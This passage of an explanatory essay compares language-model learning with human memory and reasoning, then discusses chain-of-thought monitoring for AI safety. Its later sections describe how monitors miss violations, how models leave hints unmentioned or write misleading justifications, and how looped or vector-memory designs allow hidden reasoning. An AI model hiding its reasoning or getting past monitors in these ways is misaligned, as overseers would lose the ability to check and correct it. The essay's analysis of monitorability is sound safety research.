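The window also empties when a conversation ends, whereas the hippocampus can retain an episode long after it is over. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore compare the window to working memory and give the hippocampus's role to a store of saved text that the model consults. They don't think such a store is enough, because it either grows without limit or has to be compressed by a program that may lose something important. Models also get worse as their input gets longer,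 and a frozen model can't adjust to a fundamental change in the world it works in. They recommend occasionally training the model on the stored material, much like replay, but they only outline this design and don't build it.

### One thing at a time, or all mixed up

In-context learning and in-weight learning, which changes the model's weights, differ in how long their results last and in the kinds of practice they respond to. People show both kinds of response.

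Studies, including some of badminton players learning three kinds of serve, find that people learn better when they mix different kinds of practice than when they practise one kind at a time. But when a task follows a simple rule, people learn better from blocks of related examples. In a 2016 experiment by Noh and colleagues, blocking helped by about half a standard deviation when one feature decided the category, while mixing helped by about a third of a standard deviation when the category depended on two features together. Psychologists have usually explained this with two separate learning systems, one that looks for rules and one that adjusts gradually.

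Russin, Pavlick and Frank, in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (PNAS, 2025), tested whether one small transformer could show both effects. They based their task on Noh's. Each item had two features, such as the length and angle of a line, with eight possible values each. The network saw 32 of the 64 items with their category labels and had to classify the other 32. One feature decided the category in the rule-like version, and both did in the rotated version. The network saw the labeled examples either one category at a time or mixed.

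A fresh network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples in both versions. When the categories came in blocks, training on the second erased much of what the network had learned about the first.

Russin and colleagues then trained a network on 12,000 different category tasks, all rule-like and presented in blocks, so that it learned to work out a new rule from examples in its input. With its weights frozen, the network could solve new rule-like tasks and did better when the examples came in blocks. It struggled with the rotated version.

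Finally, they let the second network change its weights as well.

| Learner | Simple rule | No simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | Blocks better | Mixing better |
| Network, weights only | Mixing better | Mixing better |
| Network, context only | Blocks better | Poor |
| Network, both | Blocks better at first | Mixing better |

The combined network reproduced the human pattern because its two kinds of learning interact, with the weights changing most when in-context learning fails. In ordinary training, the error signal at the output is one minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the examples in the input have made the rule clear and the network gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the signal is 0.01 and the weights hardly change. If the network is guessing between two categories, the signal is 0.5, which is fifty times as large.

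This predicts a trade-off between learning quickly and retaining what was learned. Russin and colleagues randomly stopped the network from attending to some of the examples, a rough equivalent of burdening a person's working memory. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, so its weights changed more. Once the examples were removed, it retained what it had learned better than a network that had used them freely. Similarly, people who have to learn many associations at once take longer to get them right but retain them better, and recordings of their brain activity show stronger error signals during learning.

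The network preferred blocks partly because its 12,000 practice tasks came in blocks, as Russin and colleagues acknowledge. Better evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no such practice. These models read where nine coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid, with colour deciding one coordinate and animal the other, and had to place the other sixteen combinations. Both did well, and did better when the examples came in blocks. People also did better with blocks in a 2022 experiment, in which 47 of 58 participants generalised after blocked practice and 36 of 60 after mixed practice. Russin and colleagues suspect that models pick up the preference from human writing, which tends to put related examples together. If so, the preference does not come from any similarity between a transformer and a brain.

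When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that no simple rule was available, both language models did badly. People who can't find a rule can still improve by trial and error over many attempts, and the network that could change its weights did the same. A released model can learn only from its input. This makes it flexible, but it doesn't retain what it learns, and it has no other way to learn when it can't work out the pattern.

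### Why developers do not leave learning switched on

Continued training on whatever a model encounters would let it keep learning, but it can erode abilities the model already has. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts at this. In one study, models with 1 to 7 billion weights got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge as training on new instructions continued, and the larger models lost more. In another, training on a series of new tasks also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions and the effects of their safety training.

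The damage may be less permanent than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite work finding that part of the loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has changed how it applies it to the task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed largely prevented that part of the loss. Mixing old text into the new also helps, much as replay is supposed to. With a small stock of earlier training text and a carefully raised learning rate, models of up to 10 billion weights learned new material with almost no loss on the old.

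That method suits a company that updates its model every few months. It doesn't let one copy of a model learn from the work it has just done, and the company would have to repeat its safety tests after each update. Most recent research has therefore looked for ways to accumulate experience outside the model's main weights, which stay frozen.

### Notes from earlier attempts

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) let a frozen model write notes after each attempt at a task and search them during later attempts. In each of the 97 tasks, a simulated customer asked a bank for something, and the model had to find the right policy among about 700 documents and take the right actions. Each model tried every task four times and could always search the policies, so any improvement had to come from the notes.

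After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded. In one version, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a note with a rule for what to do in such situations. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes based only on whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% with notes based on corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. It solved 48 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, up from 26 on its first.

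When Mistral solved a task using notes from corrections, it solved the task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for notes from verdicts. Sonnet's rate with notes from corrections was 83%. The researchers ran each condition only once, and all three work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

A more serious objection is that the models might just be looking up answers, since they saw the same 97 tasks four times. Tablan and colleagues reply that the notes contain general rules, and that each model also improved when it read the other's notes. Mistral scored 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, well above its score with its own. But both models faced the same tasks, so any answers in one model's notes would help the other too.

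Their own results suggest that little general learning took place. The models attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round the notes contained lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet first-round success was close to that of the models without notes. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks have little to do with each other. That may be right, but the gains so far show improvement on repeated cases, and we would expect someone who had worked at a bank for a month to handle new cases better too.

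### Turning conversations into weight changes

A more brain-like approach would let experience change the weights without the heavy computation of ordinary training. Suri and Manocha (2026) write in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* that existing memory systems have "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". A released model does have something like a cortex, in that it holds a great deal of learned knowledge, but it has stopped learning.

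Their system adds a second network, trained in advance, that reads the language model's internal vectors for each past conversation and compresses them into a summary of fixed size. The network then uses this summary to produce an adapter, a small set of changes to the language model's weights, in a single pass. The system also searches the old conversations for relevant passages and puts them in the input, so it has both a slow memory and a fast one.

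Suri and Manocha tested it on three open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, using questions about long conversations between two people.

| What the model could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 22–24% |
| Retrieved passages alone | 41–48% |
| Both | 48–55% |

With neither the adapter nor retrieval, the models got 1 to 4% right on a subset of these questions, so the adapter clearly stores something. It also adds to what retrieval provides. On the roughly one-third of questions where the search missed the relevant passage, the adapter raised accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. When Suri and Manocha supplied exactly the right passages, it still added about 5 points in two of the three models.

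Ordinary training on the conversations did worse as the history grew. Without any retrieved text, a model with all its weights trained this way got 33 to 39% right on the first benchmark, more than the adapter alone. On a second benchmark, with histories four and a half times as long, it got 5 to 8%, while the adapter alone got 15 to 16%.

On those longer histories, adding the adapter to the retrieved passages gained only 2 to 6 points, which could be chance. On questions about facts that had changed during the conversations, such as a person's new job, two of the three models did worse with the adapter than without it. There were only about 30 such questions, so this may also be chance, but such mistakes would be expected if the summary blended old facts with new ones. An adapter that answers fewer than one question in four is a poor substitute for a person's memory of past conversations,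 but it does show that experience can be stored in a model's weights without ordinary training and without the collapse on long histories. Nobody knows yet how well this works in larger models.

### Reasoning without new memories

People sometimes compare a language model to someone with amnesia. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, lost most of his ability to form new memories in 1953, when a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could still hold a conversation, solve crosswords and score above average on intelligence tests. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he once kept the number 584 in mind for at least fifteen minutes by inventing sums that led back to it. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten the number and didn't know that anyone had asked him to remember one.

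Nobody concluded from Molaison's inability to form lasting memories that he couldn't reason. If that inability doesn't rule out reasoning in a person, it can't by itself rule it out in a model. Molaison and the model both lack the ability to accumulate experience, but this may hardly matter for a single problem that fits within one conversation.

Comparing a model to Molaison understates what each can do. A model can reread every word of a conversation that Molaison would have forgotten after a few minutes, and it can go through pages of notes before each reply. But Molaison could silently keep the number 584 in mind without notes, and his brain kept changing with use. Over three days, he got steadily better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. A frozen model cannot improve in this way.

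This kind of learning matters most for expertise. Russin and colleagues give the example of chess, where a beginner can learn in minutes how the pieces move but needs years to develop a feel for complicated positions. A model can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game from its input, and notes can remind it of mistakes it has made. But years of play also change what a person notices on the board before calculating. A released model gets nothing comparable from its own games until its developers train a new version.

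## Why does the answer matter for AI safety?

People find it easier to trust each other's work when they think alike. A manager who reads an accountant's workings can usually see where a figure came from and guess how the accountant would handle an unusual invoice. If language models reason as people do, people could oversee them in much the same way. If they don't, a model that behaves well on familiar tasks may do something unexpected on new ones, and its written reasoning may not accurately explain why. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that a model will generalise from human principles as a person would.

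### Building systems that think like people

One response is to build systems that do reason like people. The AI company Conjecture made this its main safety project in February 2023. Its goal in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most kinds of thinking, and an aligned one would also have the right goals. Conjecture thought a system whose limits people can know in advance would be far simpler to build than an aligned AGI.

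According to the explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A chess player could follow its reasoning and judge which positions would be too hard for it, whereas nobody can follow a program that searches through millions of positions.

Conjecture gave few technical details about the proposal because it thought most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It also posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong, where readers disagreed about it. One thought it had so little connection to other safety research that it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another liked that it was different, reasoning that nobody knew how to align an AI anyway.

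On a later page, Conjecture describes a more modest approach in which developers would train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly as components of a larger system, and automate existing workflows. Splitting a job into parts lets people check the parts separately, but a part can pass its check without doing the work the way a person would.

If the parts are language models, this plan assumes that humanlike outputs come from humanlike steps, as does the hope that imitating human text produces humanlike thinking. If a component receives 17 × 24 and writes 68, 340 and 408, a checker can confirm all three numbers, but not that the component got 408 by adding 68 and 340. Models trained on the cup swaps merged them instead of following the ball, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 often followed a hint without mentioning it.

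Humanlike outputs don't imply human limits. When GPT-5.5 doesn't write out its steps, it is probably far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so anyone who expects it to have a person's strengths and weaknesses would misjudge both. Building a system from smaller components reduces this problem, because the system can do less between checks. Reading a model's chain of thought can help for a similar reason.

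### A limit that helps overseers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the transformer's design makes some of its reasoning readable. About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote the paper.

A model can return a result to its first layer only by writing it down, so when a computation needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some of the intermediate results in the text. Models learn to write from human text, so the words in a chain of thought usually mean roughly the same thing to the model as to a reader. A person or another model can therefore read the chain and check it for signs that the model intends harm.

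This safeguard depends on a difference between transformers and people. A person can follow the ball through twelve swaps in silence, and nobody watching would know where they think it is. A model that can't do this in one pass has to write the positions down. Xin's experiment on the lettered boxes supports the argument for tasks of this kind, because the largest models' answers depended on what they had written.

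OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can work far better than monitoring only its actions and final answers. Korbak (2025) said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that models struggle to leave information out of their chains of thought even when instructed to.

The argument covers only long serial computations, though, not short decisions. Even then, the design guarantees that information passes through the tokens, but not that a reader will understand them. Korbak warns that training may cause chains to drift from ordinary English. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore recommends combining chain reading with other safety methods, and acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

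### How much can happen between two words?

Applying this argument to a particular model requires knowing how long a computation the model can do before it has to write. Counting layers gives a rough answer, but one layer can involve many steps in a row, and it's unclear what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure.

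They treat a network as a circuit, much as the TC⁰ proofs do, except that the wires carry numbers instead of 0s and 1s. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one, again counted along its longest path:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

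Here $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The number of gates in $C$ must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a giant lookup table like the one in Block's conversation machine could make a long computation look short.

Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation that a model can do between points that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought.

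Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden neurons then replace any negative sum with zero. Neurons in the same layer work in parallel, so a layer takes only as many steps as one neuron.

| Layer | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
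|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The first layer has nothing to add because there is only one input. Adding four numbers takes two steps because a gate can add only two at a time, so the circuit adds two pairs and then adds their sums. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, the circuit would add 1,024 numbers instead of four, which would take ten steps each time, and the total would be 25.

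For Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the same method gives

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

steps, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's full length of 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the total is 11,662. With 1,024 tokens it is 11,522, so the length of the text hardly matters.

These figures are upper bounds on what the model could compute. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of one circuit that works, and a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator, which misses some simplifications a person would spot, gives 14,856 for the same model. The trained model may also use far less depth than its design allows. Many models in Xin's tests had enough layers to merge four swaps but still couldn't do it without writing.

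It is also hard to say what number would be safe. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a threshold suggested by Fabien Roger of Anthropic, under which a model still relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 steps in a row without passing through words. Roger counts about 400 steps for a whole pass of GPT-3, so his steps must be much larger than those Brown-Cohen and colleagues count. Experts on circuits told Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. For example, 80 layers are enough for about 262,000 cup swaps in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

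### More like a brain, harder to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how the bound grows for other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the vectors, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of steps in the chain of thought. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
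| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Chain of thought kept as vectors | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A standard transformer with 62 layers can pass a result upward at most 62 times before it writes a token. A recurrent network with the same number of layers can also pass a result to the next token within a layer, which allows up to 1,062 moves over 1,000 tokens.

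A latent-thought model, which feeds vectors back in place of tokens, can do more computation in sequence before it writes a readable word. With 1,000 such vectors, a 62-layer model could run 62,000 layers in sequence. For a model like Gemma 3 27B, the bound on unreadable sequential steps would rise from about 11,500 to about 11.5 million. The higher bound assumes that nobody can read the vectors, but tools that translate internal vectors into words might make some of them readable.

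Lasting memory adds opaque depth only if people can't read it. The notebook that let models keep a secret word in Hangman adds none, because it is text. If a model stores its memories as vectors, it can read them, compute further and save the result, so a hidden computation can continue from one conversation to the next. An adapter that turns conversations into changes to a model's weights could have the same effect if each new adapter built on the last.

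Each of these changes would make a model's structure more like a brain's. The feedback that Mozer and colleagues want would let a model track a changing situation, so it would no longer need to write out its reasoning. Human reasoning is very opaque in this respect, since a person can think all day without saying a word. Making a model more brainlike therefore partly conflicts with making it easier to check, and Conjecture's proposal needs the steps to be both humanlike and visible.

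### The case for looped models

Looped transformers bring this conflict into commercial models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that studies have found they can match standard transformers with 50 to 90% less computing power. That figure may be optimistic, because running 100 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 200 layers once. The clearer saving is in memory, since the computer stores only half as many weights. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* suggests that a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers and cost less to run.

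Looping also doesn't stop a model from writing out a chain of thought. Raschka points out that a looped model may write fewer intermediate steps because it computes more between tokens, but that a larger ordinary model would do the same. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Pachocki says, it still has to write out long computations.

The stronger worry is that a developer may be able to raise the number of loops in a looped model without further training, which nobody can do with the layers of an ordinary model. Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, could use 64 afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt noted that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. Larger looped models have so far used fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model from July 2026. This suggests that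 very deep looping may not be worth the extra computation, though nobody outside the companies knows whether that holds for the largest models.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that some researchers think companies should never give up any readability for performance, because the first to do so weakens the norm for everyone. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, including Korbak, wrote in an open letter that companies should not proceed with developments that make models harder to monitor while relying on monitoring for safety.

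### Losing readability without a new design

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's chain of thought was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki had said that week that monitoring would probably get harder even without changes to the architecture, and his essay gave three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and better training on text lets them do more without writing anything down.

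Later statements support this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), co-written by Pachocki, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. It also found that some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a written chain, so architecture is part of the explanation. The paper acknowledges that its measures are indirect. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report on the next Astra model, which describes a further decline in monitorability in some tests.

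The same OpenAI study found that models can do more without writing when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of a model's average surprisal in bits. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between perplexity and how much a model can do without writing. Training on text aims to lower surprisal, so ordinary progress reduces what a model has to write down, even if its design stays the same.

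Developers could choose a smaller model with a longer chain of thought. Inc. Russia describes an earlier OpenAI finding that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. Pachocki also hopes to combine reading the chain with programs that analyze the network's internal vectors.

More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a UK government simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has explained the difference, and the number of records is not public. The chain of thought may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for the violations.

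Training might also make chains more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing chains that reveal more about their output. Monitoring improved in three models whose earlier training had made their chains harder to monitor, and also in models without that problem. But a chain can help a reader predict an answer without describing how the model reached it. For example, 68 and 340 would help someone predict 408 even if the model had got it another way.
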